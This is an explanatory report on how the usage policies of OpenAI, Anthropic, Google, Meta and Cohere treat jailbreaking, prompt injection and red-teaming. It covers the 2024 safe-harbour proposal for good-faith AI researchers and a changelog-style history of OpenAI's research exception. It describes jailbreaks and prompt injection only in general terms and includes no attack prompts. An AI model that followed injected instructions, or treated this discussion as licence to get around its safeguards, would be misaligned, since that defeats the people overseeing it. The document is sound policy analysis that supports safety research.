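# How OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta usage policies treat research, red-teaming and jailbreaking

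## Which rules decide whether someone may test an AI model's safeguards?

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, publish rules on what people may do with them. The main document is the usage policy, or acceptable use policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions, on uses ranging from spam to weapons. The companies also use safeguards to stop their models from giving harmful output. These include refusals trained into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid users from bypassing these safeguards.

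That prohibition is a problem for independent researchers, who test safeguards by attacking them. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect such work from lawsuits and account bans. The companies have revised their rules several times since. Whether someone may run a particular test now depends on half a dozen kinds of document, which sometimes conflict.

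### Why a test looks like an attack

A safeguard has to hold against someone who is trying to defeat it, so a serious tester does more than politely ask a chatbot once for something dangerous. The tester tries to jailbreak the model, which means prompting it to produce output its safeguards should prevent. Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's or developer's instructions. Users usually carry out jailbreaks themselves, but they are usually the victims of prompt injection.

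The evidence that a jailbreak works is the harmful output it produces, so a successful tester breaks the policy twice, by getting around the safeguard and by generating the content. A tester whose jailbreak fails may still face enforcement. According to the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company's automated systems and human reviewers look for "attempts to circumvent safety protections", and an attempt doesn't have to succeed to count.

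A tester and an abuser can send exactly the same prompt, so a filter that works on the text alone can't distinguish them. Account history adds some context, but it can count against the tester, because a thorough tester may send hundreds of variations on one dangerous request, while an abuser can stop at the first that works. The two differ in why they asked and what they do with the answer, both of which lie outside the conversation.

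Testing a model's safeguards is usually called red-teaming, but the name does not settle whether a test is allowed. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, trace the term to computer security, where a red team is authorized to imitate an attacker. In AI, the term now also covers outsiders who attack released models, with or without the company's consent.

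Good-faith research is a narrower idea. Longpre and colleagues start from the US Department of Justice's 2022 definition, which requires a researcher to act solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, to work in a way designed to avoid harm, and to use the results primarily to promote security or safety. The department wrote the definition with security flaws in mind, and Longpre and colleagues extend it to any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally disallows.

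They need the extension because a jailbreak often involves getting a model to write something it should have refused to write, without breaking into any system. A promise that covers only security research can therefore leave a jailbreak researcher unprotected. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page reflects this gap. HackerOne, which hosts flaw-reporting programmes for other organisations, offers them one standard promise for conventional security research and a separate one for AI research, which covers "safety bypasses". It launched the AI version only in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026).

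### The documents and whom they bind

Klyman explains that a usage policy gains legal force when the developer writes it into the terms of service, which are the contract between company and user, or into the copyright licence that comes with a model. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026, use the first method. They cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where a separate version applies. Anyone who uses ChatGPT under these terms agrees to follow the usage policies, and OpenAI may close the account of a user who breaches them.

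Businesses and developers accept a different contract, which covers services including the API (application programming interface), through which a program can send prompts directly to a model. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, a customer must not violate OpenAI's policies or permit its own end users to do so. A shop that builds a sales assistant on an OpenAI model may therefore breach its contract by inviting outsiders to attack the assistant before launch. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version current in December 2026, has the same reach because it applies directly to anyone who submits inputs to Claude, including people who use it through a cloud provider or someone else's app.

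A model licence matters where people can download the model. Meta released its Llama models this way, letting people run the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on their own machines. Meta has no account to suspend, so it has to set its rules in the licence. Google does something similar with its *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters on a family of its medical models. Klyman doubts that such licences can do much against a determined individual. A developer has few ways to monitor a model on someone else's computer, and it is unclear whether copyright, on which the licence depends, covers model weights at all. Companies that license a model are more likely to comply, since their lawyers will generally want them to.

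The documents described so far restrict testing, but a vulnerability disclosure policy can also permit it. Such a policy sets out how outsiders may look for flaws and how they should report them. A bug bounty pays for reports within a stated scope. Either can include a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. HackerOne notes that adopting one of its safe harbours does not change what a programme covers, so researchers should check the scope first.

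Researchers can apply to access programmes, through which companies give selected applicants free credits, deeper access to a model or, in some cases, looser safeguards. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences in which approved users work with adjusted safeguards. This helps a biologist whose ordinary questions keep triggering a filter, but Anthropic's usage policy does not treat such access as permission to attack the filter.

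Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective 30 July 2026, give a service's additional terms priority over the general terms when the two conflict.

If a user breaks its rules, Anthropic reserves the right to warn them or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, though it adds that running into a real-time block is not by itself a violation. At Google, repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the user's AI products, their whole Google account, or both, so a researcher's email could be affected too. In *Safety checks*, a guide for API customers, OpenAI warns that an entire organisation can lose access after repeated violations. OpenAI and Google both offer appeals. Companies could also sue, which Longpre and colleagues treat as a real deterrent. Klyman found little public information about enforcement, so it is hard for researchers to know how often companies use any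 of these powers.

### Four ways to write the clause

A company's rules may not mention circumvention. Some models have no usage policy at all, and Klyman lists several, including xAI's Grok-1 and Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B. He suggests that some developers leave use restrictions off research models because restrictions could deter red-teaming. Leaving circumvention out of a policy helps testers much less if the policy still bans harmful content, because a successful jailbreak produces that content.

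By contrast, OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and the clause contains no exception for research.

Other companies ban jailbreaking and prompt injection but exempt approved testers. Anthropic prohibits both "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and Google prohibits both "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs".

The last form is a ban with an exception for research that meets stated conditions. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had such a policy in early 2024, which Longpre and colleagues reproduce. It allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks on Cohere's API. Users had to immediately report any output that violated the policy, and could use such output only to document the results responsibly.

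The Anthropic and Cohere clauses work on different principles. Anthropic's makes an exception for people or institutions that the company has approved in advance, so two people who run the same test with the same care are treated differently if only one is approved. Cohere's protects anyone who reports what they find and harms nobody. Testers don't need to apply, and one without a university affiliation has the same protection as a professor.

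There is a good case for requiring approval. The company knows which accounts to leave alone, researchers know before they start whether they may test, and for the most dangerous subjects it seems reasonable to check who is asking. But approval also lets the company choose who tests it. Longpre and colleagues worry that companies will favour researchers who have connections or share their values, and report that applicants to access programmes are often never told they were rejected.

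The obvious objection to conditions is that an abuser will claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that the claim would fail when someone examined it afterwards, because an abuser will not have reported the flaw or prevented the output from causing harm. This seems right about lawsuits, which come afterwards anyway. It is less convincing about account bans, because an automated system acts within seconds of the prompt, before anyone has had a chance to report anything. Longpre and colleagues concede that protection from suspension may need a review in advance, or at least a fair appeal afterwards.

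Conditions also protect very little if the company alone decides whether a researcher met them. Longpre and colleagues found that in early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith under their security research policies. Google similarly says in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) that it "may make exceptions" on scientific and other grounds. It does not say what a scientist must do to earn one, so researchers have nothing to rely on before they begin.

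### A doctoral student's experiment

Suppose a doctoral student in the United States pays for a ChatGPT subscription and wants to measure how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice in response to adversarial prompts. She has 200 dangerous questions and ten adversarial phrasings of each, for a total of 2,000 prompts. She will publish the failure rate but won't share the harmful answers. Her study would be good-faith research under the Justice Department's definition if that definition were extended to cover safety.

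Her subscription puts her under OpenAI's consumer terms, which ban attempts to bypass safety mitigations, and her adversarial phrasings are such attempts. The terms also ban extracting output "automatically or programmatically", which rules out using a script to send the prompts and collect the answers. Typing all 2,000 prompts by hand would avoid the second ban but not the first.

The same terms bind the researcher to OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026. These forbid "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing", which fairly describes her whole project. A later sentence permits research, model evaluation and benchmarking, but it is in a section about training other models on OpenAI's output and applies only "within these boundaries". The natural reading is that ordinary evaluation is allowed but circumventing safeguards is still banned.

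She might move to the API through her laboratory's account, where users normally send prompts by program. The business contract would then replace the consumer one, but a 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement also bars customers from bypassing safety mitigations. Repeated violations could now cut off everyone in the laboratory.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public bug bounty for safety flaws on 25 March, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI also runs occasional private campaigns on particular kinds of harm, such as biological risk. She could apply to these, though OpenAI would choose the subject. Her result, a failure rate of 7 percent, is also an awkward fit for a bounty. It is a good example of what OpenAI meant when it explained, in a statement TechTarget quoted in 2023, that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

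A researcher can ask OpenAI for permission. The company may grant "specific partners" exceptions to its usage policies case by case, after weighing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitment to comply. The one example it gives is work for national security, intelligence and law enforcement. A researcher access programme might give her credits, but using them to circumvent safeguards would still break the rules unless the programme's terms also lift the ban on circumvention.

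Or she could download an open model and test it at home, under whatever its licence allows. Longpre and colleagues say so much red-teaming in early 2024 used Llama partly because no company could close the researcher's account. Her result would be publishable, but it would describe a different system from the one she set out to study.

At another company, the answer would depend on how the clause is written. To test Claude, she would first need Anthropic's authorisation, which she might get through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which invites outside testing for jailbreaks. To test Gemini, she would need a place in one of Google's testing programmes. Under Cohere's 2024 clause, she could have started immediately and, with a 7 percent failure rate, would have had 140 harmful answers to report.

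## What did researchers ask AI companies for in March 2024?

The March 2024 letter asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and not to close those people's accounts for doing it. Longpre and colleagues made the case in a companion paper dated 5 March 2024. It has 23 authors, most of them at American universities, and the three lead authors worked at MIT, Princeton and Stanford. Several of the others had published jailbreaks, so the request partly concerned their own work, and they acknowledge that the proposal grew out of their own experience. The letter also had support from outside this group. The journalist Lucas Mearian reported that its signatories included Ivy League professors and executives from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

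Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues presented the paper at ICML, a large machine learning conference, in July 2024. The March abstract had proposed "indemnifying" safety research, which could suggest that companies would pay researchers' legal costs, although the promises the authors drafted had never included money. *Position*, the conference version (2024), used "protecting" instead.

### Why they wrote it

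The idea came from a safe harbour for people who study social media platforms, proposed in 2022 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. Some of those researchers had reported account suspensions and letters from company lawyers. Longpre and colleagues feared that AI researchers would face the same treatment, and thought AI companies had even more control over who could study them. Many social media posts are public, but only the person who asks a chatbot a question sees the answer, and asking usually requires an account.

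AI companies had also said they wanted outside testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) points out that leading companies promised the White House in July 2023 to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". OpenAI likewise wrote in its publication policy that it was important for the broader world to be able to evaluate its products. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask what research exemptions its usage policy allowed, and got no reply.

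In late February 2024, OpenAI described The New York Times's tests of ChatGPT as "hacking". The newspaper was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and its lawyer answered that it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying, according to VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor*. Longpre and Kapoor told VentureBeat that the episode showed why researchers needed protection.

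### Seven companies compared

The paper's main evidence about company policy is a table covering seven companies in early 2024. Longpre and colleagues checked how researchers could access each company's main model, whether the company paid for security reports or promised not to sue, and how openly it enforced its rules. "Deeper access" means seeing more than the model's final output, such as the scores it assigns to the most likely next words.

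| Company and model | Public API | Deeper access | Researcher access | Bug bounty | Legal safe harbour | Explains enforcement | Gives reasons | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Google, Gemini | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
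| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, Midjourney v6 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Cohere, Command | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |

The companies did much better on access than on protection. The last four columns matter most to a researcher whose testing has got them into trouble, and only two of the 28 entries in those columns are a full "yes". Both are for explaining how enforcement works, which is useful but doesn't stop a company from enforcing its rules against a researcher. No company got a full "yes" for a legal safe harbour.

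The partial marks in that column cover different policies. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks but made no explicit promise about lawsuits. Meta offered legal protection, but for research on privacy and security problems such as extracting Llama 2's training data, and Meta alone decided who qualified. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to some model safety research after seeing a draft of the paper. The policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) has a later version of the comparison that splits the column into three, covering whether a company protects security research, whether it protects research on safety flaws, and whether anyone besides the company decides who qualifies.

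The table's details are also a little unreliable. In their main text, Longpre and colleagues credit OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta with bug bounties and safe harbours, but their table lists no bounty for Anthropic and no safe harbour for Google. An appendix omits Cohere from the list of companies with researcher access, although the table includes it. These discrepancies don't affect the main finding, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single entry.

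### What happened to researchers

Longpre and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. Longpre and colleagues withhold the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check how many suspensions there were, what the researchers had done or whether they got their accounts back.

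The exception is Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, who showed that simple prompts could make Midjourney's model produce near-copies of copyrighted images. Southen told VentureBeat that Midjourney responded with three bans, the first within eight hours of the results going online, and that this cost Southen almost $300. This is good evidence that a company can shut out a critic quickly and repeatedly, but weaker evidence about jailbreaking, because Southen was investigating copyright and didn't need a jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues also say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, even though many researchers were nervous about testing its models.

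Most of the paper's evidence for that nervousness comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. By these accounts, many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try something, then copy whatever went unpunished. Some choose milder attacks than they would like, or test text when images would be more revealing. Others find a serious flaw and tell only a few close contacts, because they don't know whether they may publish it. In a talk that October, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) added that researchers outside the elite laboratories worried about their careers, because they might embarrass a company they hoped to work for.

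The authors call their sample imperfect. They had talked to people who chose to do safety research, so they missed anyone who had given up the idea or never had access. They therefore probably understate how many people the rules put off. But the sample also consists of the authors and people they know, who had a stake in the proposal and may remember their worst experiences best. The paper contains no survey or count of abandoned projects, so it doesn't show how much research the rules prevented.

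The paper cites well over a dozen published studies that broke the safeguards of AI models, which suggests that the companies' rules may not prevent much research. Klyman and colleagues reply that laboratories with direct connections to the companies do much of this work, while thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. That seems plausible. If they are right, the rules mainly affect who gets to test AI models and may have less effect on the total amount of testing.

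### A promise not to sue

The first of the two proposals, the legal safe harbour, deals with two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. A company whose terms forbid jailbreaking could argue that a jailbreaker did this, although Longpre and colleagues note that the legal analysis is complicated for attacks on AI models. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Researchers were already seeking an exemption from Section 1201 for work on AI bias.

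Longpre and colleagues drafted a promise under which a company would treat good-faith testing as authorised under the anti-hacking law and make no claim under the copyright law. The company would also waive any part of its terms or usage policy that forbade the testing, but only for that purpose. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would take steps to make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

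In return, researchers must test only the systems the company has put in scope and report flaws promptly. They must not disrupt the service or violate anyone's privacy, and if they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. After reporting a flaw, they must keep it confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. That figure comes from software security, where a company can often fix a bug in that time. It suits jailbreaks less well, since a company may block one phrasing of a prompt but leave the underlying weakness in place, and a researcher who waits 90 days could still publish an attack that works.

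Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition is that the company should not have the final power to decide whether a researcher followed these rules. This rules out the sole discretion that Meta and Anthropic had reserved. They want the question settled afterwards, based on what the researcher did, and in court if necessary.

A company can give up only its own legal claims, so the promise would not protect anyone from criminal prosecution. This matters most for image and video generators, because producing certain images is illegal in some places whatever the purpose. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, and Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to give similar guidance for AI. They based the proposal on US law and left other countries for later work.

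### A promise not to close accounts

A researcher who is safe from lawsuits can still lose the account they need for their work. Longpre and colleagues proposed a technical safe harbour to prevent this, but its wording is more cautious. A company would say it "will not" take legal action, but would promise only "all reasonable efforts" to avoid penalising good-faith researchers' accounts. It would also agree not to limit research merely because the results might go against its interests, and to restore any account it had closed by mistake.

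Longpre and colleagues propose two ways of deciding who gets this protection. The first is for companies to let universities, nonprofits or government bodies vet researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own API keys, so the company could trace any misuse to the organisation that had vouched for the user. The University of Michigan had already acted as a similar go-between for researchers studying Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues suggest trying the scheme through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government pilot that shares AI resources with researchers. They admit that companies could undermine it by working with only a few partners or leaving out their critics.

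Companies that won't share the decision could offer a transparent appeals process instead. They would publish their criteria, answer appeals within a fixed time and give reasons. Ideally, an independent reviewer would be involved.

An appendix combines the two approaches. Before starting, the researcher files a form with their name, API key, institution, topics and timetable. If the company's systems later flag the account, staff look for the form and can suspend the account if there isn't one. If there is, they check that the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, that the violations match the plan and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules. The company may still suspend an account that passes these checks, but it must explain why to the researcher's organisation or supervisor. The researcher can appeal and get a decision in perhaps 30 days.

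This would work well for a doctoral student but would have helped Southen much less, since the paper's author list shows no institution for him. Under the appendix's proposal, companies would more readily protect a Midjourney critic at a university than Southen, whom Midjourney banned. The proposal also reintroduces a form of advance registration, which the legal safe harbour does not require.

### What if abusers pose as researchers?

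Longpre and colleagues expect that abusers who claim to be researchers will be found out once someone examines what they did. To keep their accounts open, imposters would also have to pass a university's review or file a research plan beforehand, which should deter most of them.

This deals with the careless imposter, but a careful one is harder to catch. Someone could register a project, find a jailbreak, report it the same day and keep a copy of the dangerous answer for later use. Longpre described the conditions as verifiable, and a company can check whether a tester stayed in scope and reported on time. It can't check what the tester does with the answer a year later. This hardly matters for most harmful output, such as insults or misinformation, but a single retained answer with instructions for a biological weapon could be enough to cause serious harm.

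Klyman and colleagues go further and say that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That is too strong as a general claim, since testing produces harmful output and other people can copy a published attack. But they only need the narrower claim that a safe harbour gives abusers little they don't already have. This looks right for the legal promise, since few abusers were holding back for fear of a breach-of-contract suit. The promise about accounts carries more risk, because an account that stays open allows more attempts. That strengthens the case for vetting people who test the most dangerous subjects, but it is a poor reason to ban a student who measures how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice. Longpre and colleagues say that the objections to their proposal deserve fuller treatment and that the trade-offs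 need more empirical study.

### How the companies responded

The authors' accounts of private conversations are the main record of the companies' first reactions. Kapoor told VentureBeat in March that most of the companies they had contacted were willing to talk but were still only looking at the proposal, and that none had firmly committed to a safe harbour. Kapoor took OpenAI's early change of wording as a sign that companies might adopt part of the proposal.

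By June, Klyman and colleagues sounded less hopeful. They wrote that some companies supported the idea but that many legal teams were reluctant to take on a risk the law didn't require. They also reported that several companies had indicated they would change nothing until the government made them, but they didn't name the companies, which makes the claim hard to test. They now asked Congress to extend a proposed safe harbour for social media research to AI, and to expand the Defense Department's AI bug bounties to cover unsafe behaviour. In their 2025 brief, Klyman and colleagues argued that policymakers should mandate safe harbours if companies would not adopt them, and noted that the European Union had already done something similar for research on social media.

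### Five tests for a revised policy

The companies have revised their rules many times since March 2024, and a new clause can sound generous but change little. The letter and paper suggest five questions to ask about each revision.

1. May people test without prior approval? The legal safe harbour covers anyone who follows the rules, so a policy that protects only people the company has selected falls short of it.
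2. Who decides what good faith is? Published criteria and an outside judge give a researcher something to rely on. A company's sole discretion does not.
3. Are accounts protected as well as people? Longpre and colleagues say that the risk of losing an account may be enough to put researchers off, even if no company ever sues.
4. Are harmful outputs covered, or only security bugs? The authors wanted protection for research into every kind of output that a usage policy forbids.
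5. May researchers publish their results? A waiting period is compatible with the proposal, but permanent silence would defeat much of its purpose.

Cohere's 2024 clause met some of these tests and failed others. It let people attack the API without asking first, and it plainly covered harmful outputs. It also allowed testers to document their results responsibly, which probably includes publishing them. But it didn't specify who would decide what "responsibly" meant, and it included no commitment to keep testers' accounts open.

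## How has OpenAI's wording changed?

Before the March 2024 letter asked for a research exception, OpenAI's usage policy already had one, which let people circumvent the company's safeguards for research without applying first. The exception probably dates from 10 January 2024, eight weeks before Longpre and colleagues published their paper. By the end of October 2025, OpenAI had removed it and added a ban on "unsolicited safety testing". The current version, in force since 20 November 2026, bans unsolicited testing and circumvention.

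OpenAI's policy ends with a changelog of 14 entries going back to February 2021. None mentions circumvention, safety testing or research, so someone who read only the changelog would not know that the exception had ever existed. The last five entries cover the versions that matter most to testers.

| In force from | Circumventing safeguards | Research and testing | OpenAI's reason for the revision |
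|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2023 | No rule | Research using model outputs must follow the Sharing & Publication Policy | To combine two policies and give more specific guidance on high-risk industries |
| 10 January 2024 | Ban, with exceptions for work OpenAI supports and for research | Research must follow the Sharing & Publication Policy to qualify for the exception | To be clearer and give guidance for each service |
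| 29 January 2025 | Probably as in 2024 | Probably as in 2024 | To clarify prohibitions under applicable laws |
| 29 October 2025 | Ban, with no exception | Ban on "unsolicited safety testing" | To have one set of policies for all products and services |
| 20 November 2026 | Same ban, though approved partners may get exceptions | Same ban, plus a sentence that allows research and evaluation within the rules on training models | To clarify rules on training, children and high-stakes uses, and to set out approval requirements |

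### Rules for developers

OpenAI first wrote the policy for developers building products on its models. Early changelog entries cover topics such as whether an app may generate tweets. Developers had to register their applications until November 2022, when OpenAI switched to monitoring use. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, allowing anyone with a browser to try to break the safeguards.

On 15 February 2023, OpenAI merged its separate policies on uses and content. A copy on GitHub lists banned uses by subject, including malware, fraud and political campaigning, but has no rule against bypassing safeguards. A jailbreak could still violate the policy if it generated banned material, such as "hateful, harassing, or violent content", and the list made no exception for testers. If the doctoral student had run her 2,000 prompts that year, some of the 140 harmful answers might have been violations,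 depending on their subject, but the 1,860 failed attempts probably would not have been.

The 2023 policy mentioned research only to state that using model outputs in research was subject to the Sharing & Publication Policy. This placed a condition on researchers without exempting them from any of the policy's bans.

The GitHub copy may be incomplete. The Decoder reported that the text in force until 10 January 2024 explicitly excluded "military and warfare", but the GitHub copy does not contain those words. Either the copy leaves out some details or OpenAI added the words later in 2023 without a changelog entry. OpenAI may therefore also have had a rule on safeguards before 2024, though there is no sign of one.

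### The 2024 exception

OpenAI completely rewrote its usage policies in January 2024. The new version had one list of rules for everyone and two more for people who built on its models or published custom chatbots in its store, according to *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. A spokesperson said the company wanted universal principles that were "easy to remember and apply". Press coverage focused on military use after The Intercept (2024) reported that OpenAI had "quietly deleted" its explicit ban on it.

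WiredWhite, a third-party website, reproduced OpenAI's four universal rules in a copy from July 2024. The fourth, headed "Respect our safeguards", told users not to circumvent safeguards or safety mitigations. It exempted work "supported by OpenAI", such as that of experts in the company's Red Teaming Network, and anything "related to research conducted in accordance with our Sharing & Publication Policy".

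The Red Teaming Network is a pool of outside specialists OpenAI calls on to test particular models, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year. The first exception therefore covered people OpenAI had chosen, while the second covered anyone else who followed the publication policy. The second exception worked on the same principle as Cohere's clause.

The other three rules also suited testers better than the 2023 list had, because they mainly prohibited harm rather than whole categories of content. They required users to obey the law, not to use the service to harm themselves or others, and not to use its output to harm others. A tester who gets a chatbot to write a scam email and only records the result has not scammed anyone. Under the universal rules, at least, the student had a good argument that neither her jailbreaks nor the answers they produced broke the policy.

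OpenAI may have written the exception before the letter, but the July copy can't prove it because it dates from four months after the letter. The changelog has no entry between January 2024 and January 2025, so the July text should be the same as the January 2024 text. However, OpenAI may not have recorded every edit. Longpre and colleagues also wrote in March that it was unclear how OpenAI's stated support for outside evaluation related to its terms and their enforcement, which would be odd if the usage policy already linked the two.

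The researchers most likely wrote the passage before the policy changed. OpenAI revised its safe harbour in late January after reading a draft of their paper, so much of the work was probably finished by then. They may instead have seen the exception and found it too vague to rely on. Either way, OpenAI very probably added the exception in January 2024, too early for the letter to have prompted it.

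### What did the Sharing & Publication Policy require?

The research exception depended on OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, which was written mainly for people who post the models' output on social media, show it on a livestream or use it in a book. The policy includes an acknowledgement that authors can copy, which names GPT-3, a model from 2020. In it, OpenAI also reminds users that they are dealing with "the raw model", whose biased or negative responses it does not filter. That product had far fewer safeguards to circumvent than OpenAI's current models.

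In a short section on research, OpenAI welcomes publications about its API. It asks researchers who notice a safety or security problem to report it immediately through its disclosure programme. OpenAI adds that it "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users" when a publication concerns security or misuse.

The section also lists research that OpenAI would like to see and might subsidise, including work on how people could misuse the API, approaches to red-teaming, and whether models can stay safe "even under adversarial inputs". So OpenAI probably meant this policy's exception for research to include work that tests the safeguards.

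These conditions were easy to meet. A researcher didn't need a university post, prior authorisation or an approved plan. OpenAI set no waiting period before publication and gave no instructions for storing dangerous output. The exception clearly passed the first of the five tests drawn from the March 2024 letter, because people could test without approval. It nearly passed the one on publication.

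It was much weaker as a guarantee. OpenAI did not say who would decide whether research was "in accordance with" the policy, but in practice OpenAI would, since it controlled the accounts. "Appropriate actions" could mean fixing the flaw or closing the account of the person who found it. The research section mentions the API but not ChatGPT, so the student's subscription might not have qualified. OpenAI does not promise anywhere in the document to leave accounts open or refrain from suing.

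A researcher who posted a screenshot of a successful jailbreak could also have broken OpenAI's publication policy and lost the exception, which depended on following that policy. OpenAI tells people who post output on social media not to share anything that violates its "Content Policy" or might offend others. It had the same rules on posting in September 2024, when the exception was probably still in force. OpenAI had merged the content policy into the usage policy in February 2023, so it no longer existed as a separate document.

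OpenAI incorporated the publication policy into its business terms of August 2023, making it part of its contract with business customers. That gave the policy legal force, but it mostly imposed duties on the customer.

The 2024 exception would have given a suspended researcher a reasonable argument on appeal. It was much weaker than the safe harbours in the March 2024 proposal, but OpenAI's usage policy has not offered independent testers anything as good since.

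### When did the exception disappear?

OpenAI must have removed the exception in one of its two 2025 revisions. In January it updated its "Universal Policies" to clarify "prohibitions under applicable laws". That reason fits the first of the four rules, on obeying the law, but has no obvious connection to the fourth. The update also suggests that the 2024 structure was still in place.

The next revision replaced all four rules. OpenAI had published it by 3 October 2025, when one copy was printed, and it took effect on 29 October. The exception is missing from that copy and from another printed on 7 November, so OpenAI probably removed it in October 2025, almost 20 months after the letter.

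OpenAI said it wanted "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services". That explains why it merged the separate lists, but the rule on safeguards already applied to every service, so OpenAI could have moved it into the new document with its exceptions intact.

The new policy's ban on circumvention has no qualification, though OpenAI kept qualifications elsewhere in the same list. It banned national security uses "without our review and approval", and tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". OpenAI may still have wanted shorter rules, since the new policy consists mostly of bullet points a few words long and a reference to an old publication policy would have looked out of place. Read literally, the ban on circumvention covers even the experts whom OpenAI hires to attack its models, who must rely on whatever separate agreement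 they have with the company.

OpenAI could have made a better case by pointing out that almost anyone could claim the 2024 exception, and that a company whose models are becoming more capable has reason to want to know who is trying to extract instructions for a biological weapon. But those points support stricter conditions, at least on the most dangerous subjects, and Cohere's clause was already an example of how to write them.

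### What is unsolicited safety testing?

The October 2025 revision removed an exception, and it also seems to ban more kinds of safety testing. The 2024 rules had banned only circumvention, which many safety tests don't involve. For example, a paediatrician could test ChatGPT's safety without jailbreaking it by asking 50 ordinary questions about medicine doses for children and counting the dangerous mistakes. The 2024 rules didn't ban this, but the words "unsolicited safety testing" seem to cover it if OpenAI didn't ask for the test.

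OpenAI defines neither "unsolicited" nor "safety testing". The ban appears under the heading "Protect people", in a list that also includes threats, terrorism and weapons. "Unsolicited" most obviously means that OpenAI did not invite the test. A public bug bounty is an invitation, so testing within its scope is presumably solicited, but OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty.

The ban on "safety testing" comes just before the ban on circumventing OpenAI's own safeguards, which suggests that OpenAI had tests of its own models in mind. It might instead be aimed at people who use ChatGPT to test someone else's system without permission, because the list covers uses of OpenAI's services and this item doesn't say "our", while the next one says "our safeguards". That would be a sensible rule, and it wouldn't affect the paediatrician. But the same list already bans the "compromise,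 or breach of another's system", and "safety testing" is an odd way to describe breaking into a computer. The ban could also cover tests of any system, in which case it would still apply to the paediatrician.

OpenAI surely doesn't want to enforce its ban on unsolicited tests strictly. A developer who builds a homework app on one of its models should check how the app responds to a suicidal teenager before releasing it. OpenAI probably never asked for that test, yet it offers developers moderation tools and guidance in the introduction to the same policy. If OpenAI tolerates only some unsolicited tests, a researcher has to guess whether it will tolerate hers.

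The penalties also became vaguer. In 2023, OpenAI reserved suspension for "repeated or serious violations" and said it might first ask a user to make changes. The 2025 introduction warns that breaking or circumventing its rules and safeguards "may mean you lose access to our systems", but doesn't specify how frequent or serious the violations must be.

Researchers appear to have said little in public about the new wording. Other parts of the revision got more attention. For example, Baker Donelson, an American law firm, discussed what it meant for organisations that use AI to give professional advice. The researchers' silence is only weak evidence that they didn't mind, because OpenAI hadn't listed the change in its changelog, and anyone already testing its models had little to gain from asking whether the new ban applied to them.

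The October text stayed in place for more than a year. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' policies, compared copies from June and July 2026 and found no material change. It marked two sentences as modified, but the only visible difference in them is the style of the apostrophes.

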